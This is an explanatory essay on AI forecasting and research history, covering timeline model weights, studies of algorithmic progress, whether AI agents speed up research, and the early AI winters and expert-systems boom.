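| Model | Chance by 2050 | Median date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
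| Semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights model | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |

The model with the highest weight, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. It gives little weight to the possibility of a long wait for an unknown idea, while the insights model doesn't account for computing power at all. Epoch AI suggests that the very late dates in models like this one mostly correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. The weights are the opinions of a small staff, and Epoch AI warns against reading them as precise probabilities. The weights also predate most of the progress in language models.

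Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors estimate when AGI will arrive without guessing what share of the necessary ideas has been found. As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and uses the number of failures to estimate the chance that the next one succeeds. The result depends on what he counts as a trial. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if each year is a trial, 8% if each 1% increase in the total amount of research is, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run is. The method suits someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works, but it ignores most of the evidence about how close current systems are to AGI.

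### Splitting progress into ideas, computing power and data

Measuring how much past ideas contributed is easier than guessing how many remain. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model trained with the new method needs half the computing power to match an older one, the gain is 2.

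In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to trace these gains to particular ideas. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors, including the transformer's, predicted a total reduction of 21.7 times, but the improvements combined gave a reduction of only 7.9 times.

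Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach an easy error target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Such a gap widens whenever two methods improve with scale at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the LSTM's error falls in proportion to *C*^−*a* and the transformer's in proportion to *C*^−*b*, where *C* is the computing power used in training and *b* is larger than *a*. An LSTM then needs a multiple of *C* to match a transformer trained with *C*, and that multiple grows in proportion to *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1). If *b* were 25% larger than *a*, the gap would widen tenfold each time *C* grew ten-thousandfold, even if nobody improved the transformer.

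Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 and calculate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012. Because the gains multiply, this table shows each one's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data correctly | 3.7 | 16% |
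| All smaller improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row is a 2022 correction. Developers had followed early scaling laws and spent extra computing power mainly on larger models. Researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of data should grow in the same proportion as model size, and tested this on a model called Chinchilla. The correction was valuable, but it fixed an error in how to scale an existing method, so it is hard to call it a conceptual breakthrough. That leaves the transformer as the one large idea, and it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the measured gain.

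An earlier study associated with Epoch AI attributes the gains from better methods to a wider range of advances. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 published test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved every eight to nine months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in that study at about 22,000-fold. The transformer contributed a gain of between 3-fold and 46-fold, which is between 11% and 38% of the total on the same logarithmic scale.

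The two studies differ partly because of how they treat scale. If developers had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, its advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, and a method that tracks gains by year would have recorded a stream of new improvements. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), uses a similar example to argue that the halving time is mostly an artefact. Gundlach and colleagues show that the efficiency of recent transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but shows no growth when measured against a standard transformer.

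The 72% figure is far from certain, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the result for 2023 is a very long extrapolation. The team admits that more careful tuning might have made the LSTM scale better. Even so, the two large advances still accounted for most of the gain when the gap between the two scaling rates was a quarter larger or smaller. The experiments did not test improvements in data, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning training became common.

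Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated that scaling up models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the total improvement, and better methods for 5–40%. The range is wide because better methods and scale make each other more effective. The transformer has little advantage in small models, and more computing power would have produced less improvement without the transformer, so no single division of the credit is correct.

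The contribution of data is even harder to separate. Byrnes considers a small model called nanochat, which matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5 and more efficient software 2.5. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat learns from selected educational material. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, but if his guesses are roughly right, careful selection of text did more than all the improvements to the learning method between 2019 and 2026.

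All of these studies measure how much compute a model needs to reach a given performance. The two larger ones measure performance only by how well models predict text, so ideas that made models useful in other ways, such as training on human ratings, count for little or nothing. An idea that gave models a new ability could therefore count for less than one that reduced the compute needed for an existing ability.

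### How many ideas since 2012?

The table lists the main advances since 2012 behind current language models. Those marked "arguably" might count as conceptual breakthroughs, while the others mostly made existing abilities cheaper or more practical.

| Advance | What it changed | Conceptual breakthrough? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (about 2015) | A network picks out the relevant parts of its input | Arguably |
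| Transformer (2017) | Attention becomes the core of the network, and training runs in parallel | Arguably |
| Pretraining on broad text (2018) | One model learns from general text before any particular task | Arguably |
| Learning from human ratings (in wide use from 2022) | Models follow instructions instead of only continuing text | Arguably |
| Reasoning training (2024) | Models learn to reach correct answers through long intermediate steps | Arguably |
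| Mixture of experts (2017) | Each token uses only part of a large network | No |
| Balancing model size and data (2022) | The same computing power produces a better model | No |
| Long-context methods (from 2019) | Models need less memory to read long texts | No |
| Distillation and synthetic data | Models learn from text that other models wrote | No |
| Chip-level optimisation, such as FlashAttention (2022) | The same calculation runs faster | No |
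| Five refined components | Better activation functions, normalisation, position encodings, learning-rate schedules and optimisers | No |

If any named improvement counts as an idea, the table contains 15, and a longer search would find many more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements that multiply the value of their computing power, many by about 1.2, some by about 2, and a few by about 10. It takes about 13 of the small improvements to equal one of the largest, even if none overlap. Companies do not publish everything they find, so outsiders cannot check the count. Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are double-counted, for instance when engineers restore efficiency that was lost in moving to a larger cluster of chips.

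A stricter definition leaves at most five ideas, and each is open to dispute. Hassabis regards reasoning training as a return to methods from AlphaGo. Whether the transformer counts depends on how well recurrent networks would have done with the same investment, which the comparison with the LSTM partly answers. An LSTM would need roughly 350 times the computing power to predict text as well as a 2023 transformer. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, leading developers have increased the computing power of their training runs by about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a 350-fold increase takes a little over four years. On this measure, the transformer brought progress forward by several years, but scale could eventually have produced the same result. However, the estimate leaves out the LSTM's slower, word-by-word training, and investors might not have paid for four more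 years of growth without the transformer's results.

Under the strictest definition, which counts only ideas as large as deep learning itself, there are none. Kai-Fu Lee counts this way, and many researchers did so in 2016. That year Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing, wrote in *Is Machine Learning Over Hyped?* that the machine-learning researchers he knew saw no major new conceptual breakthroughs in the recent progress. They credited refinements of algorithms from the 1970s and 1980s, run on much faster computers with much more data. Aaronson himself found the progress, including AlphaGo's victory, "genuine and astounding". His account of the researchers' views is second-hand and predates the transformer, but it is still a useful record of what insiders believed at the time.

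Aaronson thought the success of scaling up decades-old ideas could mean that more scaling would achieve a great deal more. Alternatively, he thought, the ideas that will matter decades from now may already exist as unfashionable work by a few academics, as backpropagation once did. The second possibility complicates any count of ideas, because researchers often recognise an idea's importance only after computers are fast enough to use it. A list compiled today will probably leave out some of the best recent ideas.

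The apparent rate of discovery also depends on the definition. Counting five ideas between 2012 and 2024 gives one every 2.4 years, while counting 15 gives one roughly every ten months.

### How long the missing ideas might take

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ideas of the necessary size arrive at random, one every two years on average. If AGI needs two more, they would take an average of 4 years to arrive, and if it needs 24, they would take 48 years. If ideas started arriving five times as fast, 24 would take an average of 9.6 years.

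Even with a known rate, the actual wait could differ a good deal from the average. For random arrivals of this kind, the standard deviation is 2√*n* years, where *n* is the number of ideas. For two ideas that is 2.8 years, against an average of 4. There is about a 26% chance of having both within two years and a 9% chance of still waiting after eight. For 24 ideas the standard deviation is 9.8 years, which is longer but a much smaller fraction of the 48-year average. Uncertainty about the number of ideas matters more than this random variation. Someone who thinks 2 and 24 equally likely gets an average of 26 years, which is far from the average for either case.

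The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The rate stays constant, although later ideas may be harder to find and the number of researchers may change.
- Ideas come one after another, so nobody makes progress on the second until someone has found the first.
- Every idea that arrives is one that AGI needs. If only one in three were, the 24 would take 144 years.
- Turning an idea into a working system takes no extra time.

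The second assumption contributes most to the long wait. As in the earlier example with six ideas, searching in parallel would shorten it sharply. If 24 teams each needed two years on average to find one idea, the wait for the last idea would average about 7.6 years. That is less than the 9.6 years from a fivefold increase in speed, but this estimate assumes that each team is as effective as the whole field was before and that no idea depends on another. In practice, some ideas can be pursued in parallel and others must come in sequence. Researchers could probably work on continual learning and on learning from video at the same time, but they could not have invented reasoning training for language models before they had language models.

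### Whether AI can make ideas arrive faster

AI companies now use their own systems heavily in research, which makes a higher rate of discovery a real possibility. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

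By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher, among those who run them, reached a record that month, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. These figures measure activity, and a day of agent time is not equivalent to a day of a researcher's time. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

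Agents that speed up coding and experiments have a limited effect on how fast ideas arrive if the rest of the work stays slow. Suppose half of the two years behind each idea goes into writing code and running experiments, and the other half into choosing problems, interpreting results and recognising what is promising. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, an idea takes 1.1 years instead of two, and the 24 ideas take about 26 years instead of 48. Even if the first half took no time, the 24 ideas would still take 24 years. To reach the fivefold speed-up, AI would have to accelerate work that takes up at least four-fifths of the time. OpenAI likewise expects that, as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

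*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, examines how well agents handle this harder part. The team took two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to AI agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the output and rejected both results.

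Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on work that takes a different approach from their own. But these authors knew the questions better than any outside reviewer would. A typical conference paper also contains a much smaller idea than the transformer, and if agents cannot yet produce ideas of the smaller kind, there is little reason to think they are already producing ones as large as the transformer.

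Agents have improved quickly at research tasks with a known answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. Original research requires this skill, but in CORE-Bench someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works. A weakness measured in July 2026 may therefore not last, but these results don't show that models will improve as quickly at choosing good questions.

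Nobody has a reliable measure of the overall effect. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, criticised Anthropic's evidence about automated research. It cited its own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. Forecasts are sensitive to assumptions about this process. When the AI Futures Project revised its *AI Futures Model* (2025), its median date for the full automation of coding moved by roughly three to five years, mainly because it had changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research.

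Computing power may also limit how quickly researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 8 to 29 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with roughly 350 times at the scale used in 2023. Some future idea might look useless, or even harmful, in a small model and help only in a large one. Agents could propose thousands of such ideas using little computing power, but developers could test only a few at full scale.

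## AI's early disappointments, 1954 to 1980

Three disappointments from AI's first decades can help show whether a particular obstacle needed a new idea, which a count of past ideas cannot do. Researchers later overcame each obstacle, at least in part, so it is now possible to see what had changed. The disappointments involved machine translation, an early neural network called the perceptron, and programs that searched through possible sequences of actions. They are also the usual evidence for a "first AI winter" in the 1970s.

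### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the Georgetown linguist Léon Dostert predicted that electronic translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three years". He admitted that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out, but he thought about 100 rules might be enough to translate scientific and technical writing.

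The program used six rules and a 250-word dictionary to translate more than 60 sentences. Each dictionary entry had number codes that determined what the computer checked for in the neighbouring words. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, so the code on *mayor* made the computer check the word before it for a matching code and swap the two words if it found one. The root *ugl-* can mean "angle" or "coal", and the computer used the word's ending to choose between them.

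Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, describes how limited the demonstration was. The program offered at most two translations for each word and looked only at adjacent words. The sentences included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. The team had written some dictionary codes specifically for the sentences that most impressed reporters. Dostert wanted to attract funding and got it in 1956, partly because Soviet researchers had taken up machine translation. Within a few months his enlarged team abandoned the demonstration's coding scheme.

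Programs with larger dictionaries had to choose among many more meanings. In 1964 the US government agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reproduces four programs' translations of a Russian article on space biology. In a list of seeds, two programs translated one word as "onion/bow", leaving the reader to choose, and another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that the field had reached a "semantic barrier": a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

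The committee's case against machine translation was also economic. People who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for human-corrected machine translation. A government translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words for better and quicker work, and in an average month it used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators. ALPAC acknowledged that it might have taken a different view had there been a pressing need. It preferred simpler aids, such as computer-made glossaries. In a German test, translators without such a glossary took 66% longer on average.

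ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is a better estimate for American translation research itself, since much of the rest probably went on computer equipment. He says the report ended substantial government funding in the United States for about 20 years. But Georgetown's funding had stopped after 1963 and Harvard's project had ended in 1964, before the report came out in 1966. A project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. ALPAC recommended continued support for research on language and computers as a science, and its chairman, John Pierce, proposed $2.5–3 million a year for it.

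The barrier was still there nine years later, when Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, wrote that computers could not predict meaning. Rule-based systems did improve, and the US Air Force began using one called Systran in 1970. Around 1990, instead of writing rules, researchers at IBM estimated probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*), where P(*e*) is how likely *e* is as a piece of English and P(*f* | *e*) is how likely a translator would be to turn *e* into *f*. A similar program for Russian would tend to choose "onion" over "bow" in a list of seeds, because "onion" appears more often near words such as "peas".

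In 1949, five years before the demonstration, Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had suggested that researchers treat translation as a kind of codebreaking and use statistics. Nobody could have tested this properly in 1954. By Hutchins's figures, the IBM computer's magnetic drums held about 41,000 characters, or some 7,000 words of text, whereas the IBM team of the 1990s used nearly two million pairs of sentences. Pierce had partly recognized the problem in 1966, when he warned that experiments with miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive" and that the real difficulties appeared only at a larger scale.

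Machine translation therefore improved through an old idea, new methods for applying it, and far more data and computing power. Neural networks then brought another large improvement from 2014. The statistical programs of the 1990s produced useful translations without anything that most researchers would call understanding, so Yngve's condition was too strict for useful translation. Whether he was right about excellent translation depends on whether today's language models understand what they translate, which people still dispute.

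### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron with funding from the US Navy. In July 1958 the Navy told reporters it expected the work to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The reporters saw a computer simulation learn, after about 50 attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt later built a machine with 400 light sensors that learned to recognise letters and simple shapes.

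A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. After a wrong answer, it raises or lowers the weights of the inputs that were active. Mathematicians proved that this procedure always finds weights that classify every example correctly if such weights exist. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that no such weights exist for some simple tasks.

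The best-known example is exclusive-or, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each row of the table puts a condition on the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*.

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is at least zero, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must exceed *t*. The last row requires the opposite, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

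Rosenblatt's machines were less limited than this, because they had a layer of fixed detectors between the sensors and the adjustable weights. With a detector that responds only when both inputs are 1, such a machine can easily compute exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert's more important results concerned how much of the input the detectors must cover. For instance, a machine can tell whether an odd or even number of sensors is active only if at least one detector covers all of them. A designer who did not know which combinations of sensors mattered could try to add a detector for every combination, but 20 sensors have about a million combinations and 400 have about 10¹²⁰, which is too many for any realistic increase in computing power to handle.

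The alternative was to let the network learn its own detectors. Researchers already knew that a network with an extra layer could compute exclusive-or. One unit in that layer detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. But nobody had a good way to train such a network. A unit whose output jumps from 0 to 1 usually gives the same answer after a small change in a weight, so the error doesn't show which weights to change. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls this problem a "reverse salient", a term for the part of an advancing front that lags behind the rest. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", but they had not proved it.

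According to the usual story, Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks by proving that they could make no further progress. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this version became established because it helped to justify the rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Researchers closer to the dispute had interpreted the results in various ways, and the official history changed again when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988) mocked the standard version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he had been given a part.

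The distribution of funding supports part of Olazaran's argument. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of ARPA's money went to MIT and Stanford, whose leading AI researchers favoured symbolic methods. A young researcher choosing a subject in 1970 therefore had good reason to avoid neural networks, whatever the mathematics implied about their future.

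Backpropagation solved the training problem. It replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so every small change in a weight has an effect on the error. For a weight in the extra layer, that effect is the product of three simpler ones: how the weight changes its own unit, how that unit changes the output, and how the output changes the error. A computer can calculate these effects for every weight in a single pass backwards through the network. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the general calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos suggested using it for neural networks in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

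Learning exclusive-or this way takes so little calculation that a computer of 1969 could have done it. In this case a new idea removed the obstacle Minsky and Papert had identified, which computing power alone would not have done. But the idea did not make neural networks the leading approach. Most researchers were convinced only after 2012, when a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using graphics chips, easily won an image-recognition contest.

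### The Lighthill report

Symbolic AI had made large promises too. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every job. The field's most impressive program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT for his 1971 thesis. It answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks and could follow instructions to move them. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks. At the University of Edinburgh, Donald Michie's group built a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts.

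In 1973 the Science Research Council, which funded British university research, published a review of AI by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed trying to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He wrote that discoveries in every part of the field had fallen short of the impact once promised. He argued that one general cause was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows explosively as a program's knowledge increases.

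Planning is the simplest example of the difficulty. If a program has *b* possible actions at each step, there are *b*ᵈ different sequences of *d* steps. With 10 actions, a computer that can examine a million sequences can plan six steps ahead, and one a million times faster can plan only 12. Programs such as SHRDLU avoided the problem because their artificial worlds contained few objects and possible actions, so success there was weak evidence of success elsewhere. During the 1970s, mathematicians also found that many central problems in AI were "NP-complete" or harder. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most experts think none exists.

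Lighthill's argument was sound, but according to Communications of the ACM, the Council commissioned his report specifically to justify withdrawing funds from Michie's laboratory. The Edinburgh group largely broke up afterwards, and some British researchers moved to the United States. American funding was changing because Congress, worried about the military's influence on universities, barred ARPA in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh finds it unclear whether the Lighthill report contributed to cuts outside Britain.

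Chess shows most clearly how researchers later overcame the combinatorial explosion. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking five moves ahead for each side means examining 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 quadrillion, final positions. Researchers had known since the 1950s that much of this work is unnecessary. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies. At best, this pruning cuts the number of positions to about 105 million. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the full search would take 160 days and the pruned one about half a second. At 1,000 positions a second, closer to what computers managed in the 1970s, even the pruned search would take 29 hours.

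Success in chess came mostly from applying computing power to an idea that researchers already had when Lighthill wrote, along with a great deal of engineering. Go required new ideas as well as computing power, because it has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo's networks learned which moves deserved attention and which positions were promising, and this guided a search method dating from 2006. The combinatorial explosion remains in both games, but programs do well by ignoring nearly all the possible sequences of moves, which works only if they have good grounds for choosing what to ignore.

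### How long the cures took

In two of the three cases, the central idea was older than the criticism.

| Obstacle | Main criticism | Early form of the idea | First major success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right meaning in translation | 1966 | 1949 | About 1990 |
| Training networks with several layers | 1969 | 1970–74 | 1986 |
| Searching many possible moves in chess | 1973 | 1950s | 1997 |

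The dates are debatable. If the test were a commercially useful neural network, the success in the second row would come years later. Even so, 12 to about 40 years passed between an early form of each idea and a convincing result. The simple forecasts of how long missing ideas might take included no such delay, but Weaver's suggestion had to be set aside for decades until there was enough text and computers were fast enough. The delay could be shorter today because developers have far more text and computing power, unless the idea works only at very large scale.

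These cases are a biased sample. People remember them partly because the methods that failed, or their successors, later succeeded, and there is no comparable list of early AI projects that never led anywhere. The three cases are therefore weak evidence of how often researchers overcome such obstacles.

### Did the first AI winter happen?

The usual account combines these episodes into one story, in which ALPAC, *Perceptrons* and the Lighthill report exposed the field's failures, funders withdrew, and AI entered a winter from about 1974 to 1980. Triple Ampersand (2020) describes a stronger version, a common belief that Minsky and Papert's book led to a decade and a half without AI research.

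Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, and that the only real one began in the late 1980s, after the boom in expert systems. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when one ACM member in 11 belonged to it. Its membership therefore grew about 23% a year during what was supposedly the worst of the winter. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also grew steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which the usual account treats as a golden age.

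The two sides are mostly counting different things.

| What is counted | The 1970s |
|---|---|
| Grants | Edinburgh lost much of its support, and the leading American laboratories faced stricter conditions |
| People | SIGART nearly tripled in five years, and almost 1,000 people registered for the main international conference in 1977 |
| Publications | Books mentioned AI more often, and seven textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977 |
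| Reputation | After 1975, no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for 19 years |

Haigh accepts that money became harder to get at MIT, Stanford and a few other places. Researchers from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their experience came to be treated as the history of the field. Neither Haigh nor the usual account gives a worldwide total for AI funding, so nobody has shown that overall funding fell.

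His measures have weaknesses, and he presents them as a first step. Joining a society shows interest in a subject, not paid work on it, and books that mention AI include those that attack it. Computing as a whole was also expanding. According to Communications of the ACM, American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, growth of about 20% a year. Some of SIGART's rise may reflect that expansion, although total ACM membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The evidence is still good enough to rule out a general collapse of interest.

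The AI community's growth does not show whether it was working on the right problems. Neural networks had almost disappeared from the textbooks that trained its new members. The most widely adopted one, which Patrick Winston of MIT published in 1977, left them out. Elaine Rich's *Artificial Intelligence* (1983) gave them two sentences, which said that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not succeeded. Backpropagation, a method for training neural networks, became widely known in 1986.

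## The expert-systems boom and bust of the 1980s, compared with the present boom

Neural networks were out of favour in the early 1980s, and companies that wanted AI bought expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The industry grew quickly from about 1980 and began to collapse in 1987. This boom and bust is a closer precedent for the present boom than the disappointments of the 1960s, because companies as well as governments invested heavily in expert systems.

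### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds if-then rules about a subject, and the inference engine is a general program that works out which rules apply. Suppose a computer manufacturer uses three rules to complete its customers' orders:

1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order has more circuit boards than slots, add a second cabinet.
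3. If the order has two cabinets but no linking cable, add a linking cable.

A customer orders a processor board, a disk drive and a cabinet with one slot. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller, which is another circuit board. The order now has two boards and one slot, so rule 2 adds a second cabinet, and rule 3 then adds a cable. No other rule applies, so the engine stops. This procedure is called forward chaining because it starts from the facts and works towards a conclusion. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and checks whether the facts support it.

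"Knowledge engineers" wrote the rules by interviewing experts, trying drafts on test cases and tracing each mistake to the rules that caused it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's leading promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional's decisions. His group built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. They then removed the medical rules and kept the engine as a "shell" that others could fill with rules about another subject.

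Changing the rules was harder than writing them. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 adds an unnecessary controller, which can lead rules 2 and 3 to add an unnecessary cabinet and cable. An engineer can write an exception into rule 1, but any other rule written for a separate controller, such as one for planning the wiring, will then give wrong results. A system with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of rules that might affect each other, so 3 rules make 3 pairs and 480 rules make 114,960. The rules in most pairs don't affect each other, but the engineer has to know which ones do.

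The same three rules fail when a customer orders a spare drive for a computer they already own. The system adds a controller, because nobody wrote down that rule 1 is only for complete machines. A clerk would probably find an order for one drive odd and ask about it, but an expert system handles such a case only if someone foresaw it. Researchers called this weakness brittleness. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described it while the boom was still under way. They wrote that designers focused each system on a single task and often left out the limits of its knowledge.

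### The boom

The best-known commercial system was XCON, which completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer manufacturer. DEC had tried and failed to do this with a conventional program, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built XCON, whose first release had 480 rules. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Middlesex University puts its savings at $25 million a year, while DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together.

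Evidence of savings elsewhere came largely from people with a stake in the industry. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded three AI companies, collected cases from IBM, Toyota, the British National Health Service and others in *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), written with McCorduck and Nii.

Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use, while specialists such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold shells and consulting. Two companies founded by people from MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers programmed in. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-systems company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week.

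Governments joined in, partly from fear of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, whose aims included computers that people could address in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned successfully to present this as an economic threat to the United States. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles. Britain and the European Community also started programmes.

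Strategic Computing was an early bet on scaling. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, as Thomas Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM.

### The warning of 1984

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI winter" as a worst case that might arrive within five years, though he said he did not think it very likely. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains a transcript of the panel discussion. Popular histories instead credit Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, another Yale AI researcher, with predicting the bust at that meeting, and AIWS.net's *This week in The History of AI* adds that their prediction came true three years later. Minsky was not one of the speakers in the transcript.

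| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work | DARPA cancelled the vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing |
| The Fifth Generation project fails and Japan's government immediately leaves computing | The project disappointed but ran until 1992 |
| Every start-up fails | The industry collapsed, but several leading companies lasted until the late 1990s or longer |
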